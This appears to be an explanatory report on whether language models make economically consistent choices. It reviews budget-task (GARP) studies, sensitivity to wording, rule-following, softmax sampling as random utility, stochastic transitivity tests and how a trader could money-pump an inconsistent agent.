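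In their four-model study, Wang and colleagues tested 14 roles, including several occupations, and none significantly changed any model's score. Their evidence is better than the evidence for an effect, though it doesn't cover o1-mini. There is currently little reason to think that a job title in the instructions makes a model's budget choices inconsistent.

A role can still change what the model prefers. The same researchers had the four models play economic games, such as dividing money with a stranger or deciding how much to contribute to a common pool. Roles significantly changed 36 percent of the decisions the researchers compared, and occupations changed 48 percent.

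### Moral questions

Seror's October 2024 test of 39 models shows how far scores can drop when the task doesn't involve two goods and a sum of money. Each model rated its agreement with five moral statements on a scale from 0 to 5, such as that withholding the truth is acceptable if it prevents emotional harm. The model could answer freely in one of the 161 rounds. In the other 160, it had to choose from 100 combinations of answers. These all satisfied a constraint that worked like a budget, so moving closer to its ideal answer on one question meant moving further from its ideal answer on another. Seror listed the combinations because models often made arithmetic mistakes when they had to satisfy the constraint themselves.

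Seven of the 39 models beat 95 percent of the randomized answers, but only two of those also beat 99 percent. If all 39 had chosen at random, about two would have reached the 95 percent mark, so seven is more than chance would produce, but not by a wide margin. The seven included GPT-4, a Claude 3 model and a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters, which suggests either that size matters little here or that some of the passes were lucky. Several models picked "Option 1" in every round, which amounts to choosing at random because the options were in random order.

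The list of 100 answers sometimes left out the one a model would have preferred, which can force the model to contradict itself. The randomized answers came from the same lists, so the comparison accounts for this. The moral subject, the use of five dimensions instead of two, and the long menus could each have contributed to the weak results, and Seror's design can't separate their effects. GPT-3.5-Turbo had already done poorly with a menu of 11.

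### Models released in 2026

There appear to be no published budget-task scores for any model released in 2026. In an August 2026 review, Andrews lists only three studies that apply GARP to language models' choices, by Chen and colleagues, Wen, and Seror. The newest model in the four-model study dates from March 2025. The AEA RCT Registry added a trial with the same title as that study, *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2026), in July, so newer results may be on the way. For now, the near-perfect scores describe models well behind those that owners would use today.

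*EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) comes closest among recent tests, though it does not check GARP. It gives agents a budget for paid tools while they answer questions. Some questions required an expensive "deep research" tool. GPT-5.4 bought it in none of 115 attempts with a tight budget, one with a medium budget and three with a loose one, although the medium and loose budgets both covered the cost. On 72 other questions, for which cheap evidence was enough, a Gemini model bought deep research 1.4 percent of the time with a tight budget and 19.4 percent with a loose one. Only the size of the budget changes in these comparisons, not the relative prices, so they can't reveal a contradiction between choices. But they suggest that a recent model can spend badly inside a longer task, regardless of how it would score on one-shot budget tasks.

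### Buying under one description and selling under another

Sensitivity to wording is more than a minor flaw in a market, because the other side, not the agent's owner, writes the offers the agent reads.

Suppose an agent values a token at 12 under one description and at 9 under another. A trader uses the first description to sell the agent the token for 11, then uses the second to buy it back for 10. The agent accepts both offers because it pays less than its current valuation when buying and receives more than its current valuation when selling. It ends with what it had at the start, minus 1, and the trader can repeat the exchange. By selling at just under 12 and buying back at just over 9, the trader could take almost 3 each time. In general, the trader can take up to the difference between the two valuations, less any fees.

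Under the first description, the agent buys the token below 12 and sells it above 12. Under the second, it buys below 9 and sells above 9. Each set of choices is consistent, so a test that uses only one description will not detect a problem. The choices form a cycle only when the two sets are combined and the descriptions are ignored: the agent prefers the token to 11, 11 to 10, and 10 to the token.

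The same thing can happen within a budget task, for example if an agent always divides its 100 points in proportion to the two numbers it sees, whatever they mean.

| Prices quoted as | Numbers for meat and tomatoes | Points spent | Agent buys | The other bundle would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units per point | 0.6 and 0.2 | 75 and 25 | 45 meat, 5 tomatoes | 67 |
| Points per unit | 1 and 9 | 10 and 90 | 10 meat, 10 tomatoes | 90 |

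This agent behaves exactly like a shopper with stable tastes who buys more of whatever is cheap when prices are given as units per point, and like one who always wants equal amounts of both foods when they are given as points per unit. It would score 1 on any number of rounds that all used the same wording. Across these two rounds, however, the agent bought each bundle when the other was cheaper, so the combined score is 0.9 and the money pump index is about 22 percent.

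GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices on the standard task were close to the first half of this pattern. When the prices were reworded, its choices were so erratic that Chen and colleagues declined to estimate preferences from them, so their data do not show two stable valuations of the same good. A trader may not need stable valuations if one wording tends to bring higher bids than the other.

Better models could be more exposed to this trade, because they can be consistent within each format and still have different preferences in each. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored at least 0.994 for consistency both with and without a menu. But in the economic games, switching from free answers to a menu significantly changed 55 percent of the decisions that Wang and colleagues compared, and it affected all four models. Buchanan and Foster likewise find that the models they studied are much better at being coherent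 about economic content than at ignoring irrelevant features, such as the order of the options. None of these experiments offered a model the same good under two descriptions and let it trade, so the size of the gap a trader could exploit is unknown.

Budget tasks could measure part of it. Chen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues scored each presentation separately, which cannot detect this fault. Scoring the choices from both wordings as one set, as Chen and colleagues did with choices from different runs, would catch an agent like the one in the table.

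## Learned economics, simple rules or stable preferences

An agent whose choices change with the wording may have no fixed valuation of the goods. A near-perfect consistency score has at least three possible explanations. The model may recognize an exercise from economics texts and solve it as those texts do. It may apply a simple rule that never produces a contradiction, such as dividing the points evenly. Or, as an owner would hope, it may have stable valuations of meat, tomatoes or money, which would also show in what it buys, sells and refuses elsewhere.

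### Three rules that pass at any prices

An agent that follows any of the rules below satisfies GARP at any prices, because each rule always picks the best affordable bundle under some utility function. The examples assume a budget of 10, where x₁ is the quantity of meat and x₂ is the quantity of tomatoes.

| Rule | Buys at prices (1,2) | Buys at prices (2,1) | Utility function it mimics |
|---|---|---|---|
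| Spend equal money on each good | (5,2.5) | (2.5,5) | x₁ · x₂ |
| Buy equal quantities | (3.3,3.3) | (3.3,3.3) | the smaller of x₁ and x₂ |
| Put everything into the cheaper good | (10,0) | (0,10) | x₁ + x₂ |

Economists call the first function Cobb-Douglas. If the agent spends s₁ on meat and s₂ on tomatoes, the product of the quantities is s₁s₂ divided by the product of the prices. This is largest when the agent spends the same amount on each good, because two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. The second function, named after Wassily Leontief, suits goods like left and right shoes, where a spare unit of one is worthless. The third treats the goods as perfect substitutes, so the agent buys whichever is cheaper to get as many units as it can.

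None of these rules requires the agent to care what the goods are, and a rule applies to far fewer choices than the utility function it mimics. Suppose an agent holds 10 units of meat and 2 of tomatoes, and a stranger offers 1 unit of tomatoes for 3 of meat. An agent that maximizes x₁ · x₂ accepts, because 7 × 3 is more than 10 × 2, but it would refuse if the stranger asked for 4 units of meat. The rule "spend equal money on each good" doesn't apply to this trade, because the agent isn't spending money, so its choice must depend on something else in the model that the budget task didn't measure.

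People also tend to prefer rules to case-by-case choice. In Halevy and Mayraz's *Identifying Rule-Based Rationality* (2022), subjects chose investment portfolios case by case and also designed a simple rule for choosing them. When asked which method they wanted for further problems, most opted for the rule. In most cases, no simple utility function could account for the rule they picked. Following a rule therefore doesn't guarantee consistency, and the three rules in the table are favorable examples.

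### How new wording can break a rule

Imagine a model that puts all its points into whichever good has the larger number beside it.

| Prices | Quoted as units per point | Model buys | Quoted as points per unit | Model buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | 1 and 0.5 | 10 meat | 1 and 2 | 5 tomatoes |
| (2,1) | 0.5 and 1 | 10 tomatoes | 2 and 1 | 5 meat |

In the first format, the larger number marks the cheaper good, so the model follows the third rule and scores 1. In the second, it marks the more expensive good, so the model spends 10 on each bundle when the other would have cost 5. This gives an efficiency score of 0.5 and a money pump index of 50 percent. This mechanism is possible, but researchers have not found it in a model.

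Chen and colleagues suggest a different habit to explain why GPT-3.5-Turbo did badly with reworded prices. Phrases like "50-50 split" are common in texts about dividing things, so the model may have defaulted to the midpoint when the format was unfamiliar. But an agent that always did this would have scored 1, whether it split the points or the quantities evenly. The habit can explain the low scores only if the model followed it in some rounds and not in others. Their suggestion that GPT tended to take the first or last option on a menu has the same problem, because always taking the first option is perfectly consistent when the options run from all meat to all tomatoes.

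### What each explanation predicts

| Test | Recognized exercise | Simple rule | Stable valuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar goods | High score if the format is familiar | High score, with the usual split | High score, with a split that depends on what the goods are for |
| Three or more goods | High score if the texts cover it | High score if the rule extends | High score, and trade-offs match those with two goods |
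| Disguised task | Score falls | Score holds if the rule still applies | Same trade-offs as before |
| Reworded prices | Score falls if the wording is rare | Purchases change if the rule uses the printed numbers | Same purchases |
| Choices that affect a task | Good choices only if the task looks like an exercise | Usual split, even if one good is useless | Buys what the task needs |

Adding more goods does little to separate the explanations, because all three rules extend to any number of goods. No published test appears to have offered a language model three or more goods to buy. The closest is Seror's test with five moral statements, where most models did not clearly beat chance. The last row is more useful, because an agent shopping for tomato soup has no use for meat, so a model that still spends half its points on meat is following a rule.

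### One split for four kinds of goods

Chen and colleagues estimated two numbers in each domain to describe the preferences behind the choices of GPT and of their human subjects. The first is the weight on the first good (in the risk task, on the better outcome). The second, the curvature, measures how readily the agent shifts toward the cheaper good. At a curvature of 1, the agent buys only the cheaper good if the weights are equal. GPT's weights were between 0.50 and 0.51 in all four domains, and its curvatures were between 0.47 and 0.52. The human subjects' weights ranged from 0.51 to 0.74, and their curvatures from 0.33 to 0.98.

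The next table works out what these estimates imply when a point buys 0.8 units of one good and 0.2 of the other.

| The cheap good is | Points people spend on it | Points GPT-3.5-Turbo spends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Either risky asset | 81 | 80 |
| Money today | 100 | 78 |
| Money in a month | 100 | 76 |
| One's own payment | 90 | 83 |
| Another person's payment | 30 | 80 |
| Meat | 80 | 79 |
| Tomatoes | 58 | 79 |

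The human column pools many people and may not describe any one of them, but it shows that their choices depended on what they were buying. GPT spent about 80 points on the cheap good whether the other good was meat or a stranger's income. This matches the shopper described earlier, who divides the points in proportion to the quoted rates. That rule passes GARP at any prices and gives the same choices as maximizing the utility function √x₁ + √x₂, which has a weight of 0.5 and a curvature of 0.5.

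Any one of these estimates could reflect a taste, such as fairness toward strangers or indifference between meat and tomatoes. But four unrelated tastes seem less likely to produce the same curvature, which a single rule easily explains. The similarity between runs is weaker evidence of a rule, because a model with real preferences would also repeat itself at temperature 0.

The time task is evidence against the idea that GPT solved the exercises as a textbook would. Anyone with a savings account should take the money on whichever date pays more, unless the difference is less than a month's interest. People came close to doing this, but GPT didn't. Still, GPT may have recognized the format, and familiar wording may have triggered the rule. *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty* (Choi, Fisman and colleagues, 2007) had described the two-asset task 16 years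 earlier, and many experiments since had quoted prices as units per point, the wording on which GPT did well.

### Preferences for invented money

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B with two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, for which the models could not already have learned a preference. They told the models that the currencies were "objectively equal" and exchanged one for one, but that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, 26 to 28, 109 to 111 and 407 to 413. The names were swapped in half the runs. Each model then chose between a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability and a sure sum of 10, 8 or 5 units of one of the currencies. The experiment used 400 separate sessions, 100 for each pairing of model and naming, at a temperature of 0.7.

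When the sure sum was 10 units, the model followed the reported human preference in 37.5 percent of sessions, taking the sure sum in the favored currency but not in the other. When the sure sum was 5 units, it did so in 17 percent. Taking 5 units is hard to defend because the lottery always pays at least 10 units of one currency or the other. Even a very cautious agent should prefer the lottery to 5 Tenits unless it thinks a Tana is worth less than half a Tenit, and the prompt stated that they were equal.

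A second experiment reversed the amounts, so that people now preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 to 26 and so on. Anyone who values the currencies equally would choose the larger sum, so these choices are no evidence that people favor Tenits. The models still favored Tenits about as strongly as before. GPT-4o's written answers showed that it had inferred every time that people preferred the currency they chose.

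The effect extended beyond currencies. In a third experiment, Yechiam and Tarabeih described fictitious subjects who were either reluctant or eager to accept coin tosses that could win or lose a few dollars. The models' own loss aversion moved in the same direction. Qwen weighted losses about 1.74 times as heavily as gains after reading about reluctant people, and 0.93 or 0.94 times as heavily after reading about eager ones. The number of subjects described, 43 or 10,583, made almost no difference. In a fourth experiment, GPT-4o became more loss-averse after reading a research summary that reported strong loss aversion, but the instructions told it to use only the information provided, so it may just have been following them.

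A rule like "want what people choose" predicts these results if it also gives some weight to cost, since the models copied people less often when copying was expensive. Neither stable valuations nor competent textbook reasoning predicts them. The experiments show that a model can take its valuation of an unfamiliar good from a few sentences about other people's choices, and a trading agent may read such sentences about any new token. Because the cues were in the prompt, the experiments don't show what the models absorbed in training.

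### Traders who know the textbook price

Experimental markets are a better test of learned economics because the asset has a correct price. In *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025), each trader starts with 100 units of cash and 4 shares. Each period, cash earns 5 percent interest and each share pays a dividend of either 0.4 or 1 with equal probability, an average of 0.7. After 30 periods, the experimenter buys back every share for 14. At a price of 14, the average dividend is a 5 percent return, the same as cash, so there is no reason to pay more. Groups of people often do pay more, and prices rise and then crash.

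Henning and colleagues filled each market with 20 copies of one model. Prices typically missed 14 by about 0.7 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.9 with GPT-4o, compared with about 21 for the average price in 19 human markets. GPT-3.5, the model family with the near-perfect budget scores, did worst of the six models, with a typical miss of about 5 and prices that kept climbing. Its consistency in dividing points evidently didn't keep prices close to what a share was worth, although it still did better than people.

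The good results may not require much economics either. The instructions give the buyback price of 14 and warn against paying more near the end, so a trader could get the price right by copying it from the prompt. Models also vary widely in this kind of market. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, ran a 20-period version with 14 models. DeepSeek-V3 priced the share almost exactly, while Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o Mini typically missed by more than 10. Models across this range were more willing to sell when the price was above what they had paid, a well-known human bias. The purchase price does not affect what a share is worth now, so good pricing did not mean that the agents traded on value alone.

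In *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026), six agents forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods, and higher forecasts pushed the price up. The instructions gave an average dividend of 3 and an interest rate of 5 percent, but each agent had to work out for itself that the asset was worth 3/0.05, or 60. Three of the 15 models, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, settled at or very near 60. Five others produced bubbles, in some cases with prices around 15 times the correct value.

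### Signs of recognition

Saxena and colleagues also checked whether the models could identify the experiment, which dates from 2008. They searched the agents' explanations for words that would suggest recognition, and asked each model to name the study and its main result from the instructions alone. Five models showed some sign of recognition, including all three of the accurate ones. If recognition were unrelated to accuracy, the chance of all three being among the five would be about 2 percent. But stronger models are likely both to recall the literature and to divide 3 by 0.05 correctly, so the overlap doesn't prove that one caused the other.

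The models weren't simply copying the 2008 result, because the human subjects produced bubbles and the models did not. Gemini 3 Flash used prior knowledge, sometimes citing the equation that set the market price, which the instructions had left out. When Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Mini had to forecast alongside five agents that followed price trends, it followed the trend too instead of answering 60. This was sensible because the agents earned money for accurate forecasts, and it rules out a fixed habit of answering 60.

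Disguised tasks separate recall from calculation more directly. In a matrix game, two players each choose an action, and a table lists what they receive for every combination. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) reports that leading models do well on famous games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. With anonymous random tables, performance fell to 34 percent for two actions per player, 18 percent for three and 2 percent for five. In contrast, *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) covers all 144 two-action games that can be made by ranking the outcomes from 1 to 4, most of which have no famous name. GPT-OSS, a model trained to reason before it answers, chose the action that theory prescribes almost every time. Recognizing famous games therefore seems to explain some models' success better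 than others'.

Unlike these games, budget tasks have no right answers, so a reasoning model could pass one by choosing a utility function on the spot and maximizing it correctly. Its choices would be consistent within that conversation, but it could choose a different function in another.

### Whether the origin matters

All of this is compatible with the model having preferences. People also learn tastes from books, parents and advertising, and those tastes are still real. If a model learned from economics texts to be cautious with money, and is consistently as cautious with tokens, groceries and job offers, then caution is its preference for a trader's purposes. Ouyang and Sui argue similarly that a bias has the same effect on the market whether a model "truly" has it or only reproduces it faithfully.

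This reply seems right, and it applies to rules as well as to textbook solutions. It matters how widely the disposition applies, and there is some evidence that learned economics can carry over to tasks outside the training exercises. In *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025), training on economics problems raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on such problems from 48 to 63 percent and also improved its play in strategic games that it had not trained on. The model gained a skill rather than a preference, but the result makes a widely applicable preference more plausible. Buchanan and Foster find that models choosing among risky assets trade risk against return in a fairly orderly way. They also find that the terms of this trade-off differ enough between models to produce different portfolios, which would not happen if all the models followed one rule.

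Other evidence suggests that this consistency is more limited. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models choose between standard and premium versions of everyday products. Among the ten models whose sensitivity they could measure, higher prices always made the premium version less popular and higher quality made it more popular, as expected if valuations are stable. But the average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the prompt hinted at pleasure instead of practicality. Some of these hints, such as wanting a treat, are fair reasons to spend more. Paying with a gift card is a weak reason when the buyer keeps the unspent balance, but it raised premium choices by 36 percent compared with paying from a checking account. Preferences estimated from direct questions can also fail to predict behavior in other settings. In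 *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), every model earned more for itself in games than such estimates predicted.

An owner could test whether a model's consistency extends beyond the budget task with little extra work, by adding swaps to it. After the model has divided its points, the owner offers to exchange some of its meat for tomatoes at various rates and checks whether its answers agree with its purchases.

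## Random choice and sampling temperature

A language model samples its answers at random, so two answers may contradict each other because of the model's preferences or only because of the sampling. A budget-task score does not distinguish between these causes.

### From scores to a choice

Let u_i be the score that a model gives to token i, and T the sampling temperature. The probability that the model outputs token i is

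P(i) = exp(u_i/T) / Σ_j exp(u_j/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Engineers call this formula the softmax. Suppose a model must answer "yes" or "no" to an offer, "yes" scores 1 higher than "no", and all other tokens have negligible probability. The model then says "yes" 73 percent of the time at T = 1 and 99.3 percent of the time at T = 0.2. At very high temperatures every token becomes about equally likely, and the output turns to gibberish.

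Economists had a use for the formula long before language models. In a random utility model, a person values each option at a fixed amount plus a random shock and picks the highest total. Buchanan and Foster prove that softmax sampling is exactly such a model, with

U_i = u_i + T·ε_i.

The shocks ε_i are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, in which a shock falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). To derive the softmax formula, one fixes the shock of option i and multiplies together the probabilities that each other option falls short of option i. Averaging over all possible values of that shock gives 1/K, where K = Σ_j exp((u_j − u_i)/T), which is the softmax formula rearranged. Daniel McFadden used the same model for consumer choice in 1972, but he had to estimate the fixed part from what people chose. Researchers can read the fixed part directly from an open-weight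 model, which anyone can download and inspect.

Temperature multiplies only the shocks. As it approaches zero, they vanish and the model always outputs the token with the highest score, whether that token leads by 0.05 or by 5. At T = 1, the model picks the leading token 51 percent of the time when the lead is 0.05 and 99.3 percent of the time when it is 5. A deterministic run can therefore hide that a model is almost indifferent. This matters even to an owner who always uses temperature 0, because a small change in the wording of an offer could reverse a lead of 0.05.

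Chen and colleagues found that higher temperatures barely changed GPT-3.5-Turbo's consistency, but small errors do little harm in a budget task. An agent loses almost nothing by spending 79 points instead of 80 on a good, but it loses the whole fee if it accepts a yes-or-no offer by mistake.

Within a single prompt, the scores are a list of numbers, so they cannot form a cycle. But the formula does not guarantee that an item gets the same score when offered with B as when offered with C. Only experiments can show whether a model's scores stay the same from one prompt to the next.

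### Twelve models choosing portfolios

Buchanan and Foster measured the preferences of twelve models that answered without reasoning first. Seven were open-weight models from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. The others were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each question described two portfolios by their expected return, from 2 to 18 percent, and their standard deviation, a measure of risk, from 10 to 55 percent, and the model had to reply "A" or "B". They read the open-weight models' scores directly. For the other models, they usually repeated each question 20 to 50 times at temperature 1 and counted the answers. They also swapped the order of the portfolios to check whether a model preferred a portfolio itself or just the option listed first.

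They ran six diagnostics, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Diagnostic | What it checks | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The reply is one of the labels on offer | 0.758 | 1.000 |
| Monotonicity | The model favors a portfolio with more return and less risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Continuity | Preference passes through indifference as a worse portfolio gradually becomes a better one | 1.000 | 1.000 |
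| Transitivity | Choices among three portfolios do not cycle | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios have equal chances | 0.000 | 0.836 |
| Independence | Adding a portfolio worse than both others leaves the odds between them unchanged | 0.122 | 0.920 |

Four models had no cycles, and only Claude 4.5 Haiku scored below 0.95 on transitivity. But nine of the twelve scored below 0.1 on reflexivity, meaning that when both labels described the same portfolio, each nearly always chose the same label. Adding a third, clearly worse portfolio also changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. Half the models scored about 0.5 or lower on this diagnostic, where 0.5 corresponds to a threefold change in the odds.

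Position bias has no economic cost when the two portfolios are identical, as Buchanan and Foster point out, because either label leads to the same portfolio. But their appendix shows that position also affects choices between different portfolios, and a trader who writes the offers can choose their order. Among the open-weight models, position decided none of the 1,260 comparisons in which one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It decided 14 percent of those that traded return against risk, and 42 percent of those between portfolios of about equal value.

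To estimate risk aversion, the researchers assumed that a model values a portfolio at μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. A higher β means greater risk aversion. All twelve models were risk-averse, with β ranging from about 0.003 for Alibaba's two Qwen 3 models to 0.011 for Ministral 3. For example, suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 5 percent with a standard deviation of 10, and another has an expected return of 12 percent with a standard deviation of 35. The riskier portfolio has the higher value if β is below 0.0056, so the Qwen models would usually choose it and Ministral would usually choose the safer one.

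The wording could matter as much as the choice of model. Putting the same numbers in a compact layout lowered the estimate from 0.011 to 0.004 for Ministral and from 0.009 to 0.00015 for Llama 3.1 8B, a value at which the model almost ignores risk.

Models also differed in how strongly they responded to value. One unit of value, roughly a percentage point of return, moved the scores by 1.48 in Gemma 4 31B but by only 0.04 in Llama 3.1 8B. If one option is better by one unit, Gemma would pick it 81 percent of the time at temperature 1, and Llama would pick it 51 percent of the time. The same temperature therefore produces very different amounts of noise in different models' choices.

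This also makes the diagnostics harder to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B had the best scores on both reflexivity and independence, possibly only because all its score gaps are small. Buchanan and Foster trained three models that were identical except in how strongly they responded to value. The independence score was 0.95 at strength 1, 0.86 at strength 2 and 0.50 at strength 4.

Those three models came from an experiment in training a model to have a chosen risk attitude. The researchers picked a β, computed how much better one portfolio should look than another, and adjusted the weights of Llama 3.1 8B until its score gaps matched. Extra penalties discouraged position bias and other faults. For β targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045, the trained models' choices on new menus implied values of 0.000087 and 0.00456. Position bias almost disappeared. But the more risk-averse model cycled in 5 of 120 triples,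 which lowered its transitivity score from 0.994 before training to 0.958. An owner can apparently set how cautious a model is, at least for portfolios, but the model's choices can still contain cycles.

### Whether noise explains the contradictions

Suppose a model ranks A above B and B above C. If that ranking were fixed and the noise independent, the model would pick A over C at least as often as it picks A over B or B over C. Economists call this strong stochastic transitivity. For example, if A's score leads B's by 1 and B's leads C's by 1, then A's leads C's by 2. At T = 1, the model picks A over B 73 percent of the time, B over C 73 percent, and A over C 88 percent. The property holds for any shape of noise, provided that each item's noise is drawn independently from the same distribution.

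*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven open-weight models against this condition. Each model compared every pair of 50 items in four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a self-driving car should sacrifice, which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each model made every comparison in four wordings and both orders, at its default temperature.

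They ranked the items by average win rate and measured how far triples of items fell short of the condition. Some shortfall arises by chance, so they also simulated 1,000 data sets from a fitted curve that predicts how often one item beats another from the difference in their average win rates. The curve could take any shape that never slopes downward. For nearly every model and task, the real shortfall exceeded what the simulations produced.

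The excess also appeared within each of the eight combinations of wording and order, for all 28 pairings of model and task, so mixing wordings or orders does not explain it. Its typical size ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on moral dilemmas. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

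Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several rankings, each free of cycles, and in effect draws one of them whenever it answers. Their fitted mixtures used the equivalent of one to five rankings and in most cases predicted new comparisons at least as well as a single ranking did. The proposal does not explain the result for Gemma 4 31B on moral dilemmas, where the fitted mixture reduced to one ranking even though the test had rejected a single ranking there too. The researchers acknowledge that correlated noise could produce similar patterns. The labels may also have contributed, because the published procedure labels the items in each pair with two random letters, chosen once per pair, and a bias toward certain letters would distort some pairs and not others.

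When a model answers directly with one token, sampling adds only independent noise. If such a model fails the test, its scores must depend on which pair is offered, and lowering the temperature would not fix that.

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, got a more favorable result with less demanding conditions. They offered ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 pairs of gambles from five sets, in six formats and both orders, with ten random seeds. This gave 60,000 one-token choices. One of their conditions, weak stochastic transitivity, requires only that majority choices do not cycle. The other asks whether the choices could come from drawing a transitive ranking at random each time. For any three gambles, this means that

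P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

Only 11 of 600 statistical comparisons gave substantial evidence against either condition. All 11 involved versions that Meta had tuned for chat or instructions, and seven involved Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six used the format that showed prizes with a dollar sign and chances as percentages.

The two studies are compatible. A model that picks A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent and A over C 85 percent fails the condition that Chawla and colleagues used, but meets both of those that Song and colleagues used. However, a model that chooses at random also meets both, as does one that always picks the first gamble, because Song and colleagues pooled the two orders, which would put every pair at 50 percent. This may partly explain why the untuned versions never failed.

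A trader cares about the difference between noise and multiple rankings because it affects how much the agent will pay. An agent that is indifferent between two items may occasionally pay a small fee to swap them, but it will hardly ever pay a large one. Suppose instead that an agent values A at 10 more than B half the time, and B at 10 more than A the other half. It will accept about half of all offers to swap them for a fee of 9.

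### What noise costs an agent with a perfect ranking

Random choice can lose an agent money even if the agent has a single ranking without cycles. Suppose the agent values A and B equally, and each unit of money adds 1 to an option's score. A trader keeps offering to swap whichever item the agent holds for the other, for a fee of 1. Accepting scores 1 lower than refusing, so at sampling temperature T the agent accepts with probability 1/(1 + exp(1/T)).

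| Temperature | Chance of accepting a fee of 1 | Expected loss over 100 offers | Trader's best fee | Expected loss at that fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 26.9 | 1.28 | 27.8 |
| 0.5 | 11.9% | 11.9 | 0.64 | 13.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 0.7 | 0.26 | 5.6 |
| Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 |

The trader can profit by repeating offers, without finding a preference cycle. The loss at T = 0.2 is only 0.7 units if the fee stays at 1, but the trader can change the fee. The trader earns most by charging 1.28 times the temperature, which brings in an average of about 0.28 times the temperature per offer. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 therefore cuts the loss to a well-informed trader by a factor of five, compared with a factor of forty when the fee is fixed at 1.

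This agent is safe at temperature 0 only because its scores are right. In Buchanan and Foster's main experiment, Qwen 3 14B added an average of about 1.4 to the first option's score, compared with 0.63 for each unit of value. If the same bonus applied to trades, a trader could list "swap" first and charge a fee of one unit. The agent would accept 68 percent of the time at T = 1 and every time at T = 0, so randomness would reduce its losses.

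### How the measurement changes the score

If a researcher asks the earlier agent, whose scores for A, B and C are 1 apart, for each of the three comparisons once at T = 1, its answers form a cycle 13 percent of the time. If the researcher repeats each comparison many times and keeps the most frequent answer, the resulting answers almost never form a cycle. The agent's transitivity score is therefore about 0.87 with the first procedure and about 1 with the second.

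Buchanan and Foster's diagnostics mostly score a model's typical answer. For example, a model passes monotonicity if it picks the better portfolio 51 percent of the time. This is a sensible way to recover the underlying ranking, but a trader deals with individual answers. Small samples can also make the typical answer hard to identify. The transitivity score for Claude 4.5 Haiku uses 25 draws per comparison, so some of its apparent cycles may be near-ties whose order was reversed by sampling noise.

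An owner can narrow the gap by having the agent draw several independent choices and act on the majority. With a fee of 1 at T = 1, using five draws cuts the expected loss over 100 offers from 27 units to 12.

A model may also score higher when it can see its earlier answers, because it can make later ones agree with them. Wang and colleagues kept earlier budget rounds in view, whereas Buchanan and Foster started afresh for every question, as did Song and colleagues.

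Reasoning moves the randomness to an earlier step, because the model first samples a long text that may nearly determine its answer. Two such texts can lead to opposite answers, each with near certainty, so the final probabilities after one text understate how much the answers vary. To measure that variation, researchers need to repeat the whole process, including the reasoning.

Reasoning doesn't reliably remove bias either. Buchanan and Foster had four small open-weight models explain their reasoning before choosing. All four then responded more strongly to the portfolios' value, but their position bias also grew, and its ratio to the effect of value rose by a factor of 1.6 to 3.2. In Qwen 3 8B, the bias also switched direction.

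### Whether next-word predictors must be exploitable

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that the architecture of language models guarantees that a money pump will work on them, however large they become. A language model picks words according to how likely they are to come next, and Goldstein claims that this likelihood cannot substitute for the expected value that an agent maximizes when it chooses an action.

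The argument assumes that the model assigns probabilities to possible next words and outputs either the most likely one or a random draw. It also assumes that these probabilities are consistent with what the words mean, so that "yes" to a question is as likely as "no" to its negation. Finally, it assumes that the model is uncertain about which preferences to express and that its answers reflect a mix of the possible preference rankings.

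| Ranking, best to worst | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

The rankings that put A above B have a total probability of 0.6, as do those that put B above C and those that put C above A. The model's choices therefore cycle even at temperature 0, where it always gives the most likely answer. Goldstein adds that with random draws, two rankings are enough to cause trouble.

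We can construct a Dutch book by similar reasoning. Let A and B be events that cannot both happen, and suppose the model is uncertain which of three hypotheses is true.

| Probability of the hypothesis | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

The model's most likely answers are 30 percent for A, 40 percent for B and 30 percent for "A or B". At those prices, it pays $70 in total for two bets that each pay $100, one on A and one on B, and sells a $100 bet on "A or B" for $30, so it loses $40 whatever happens.

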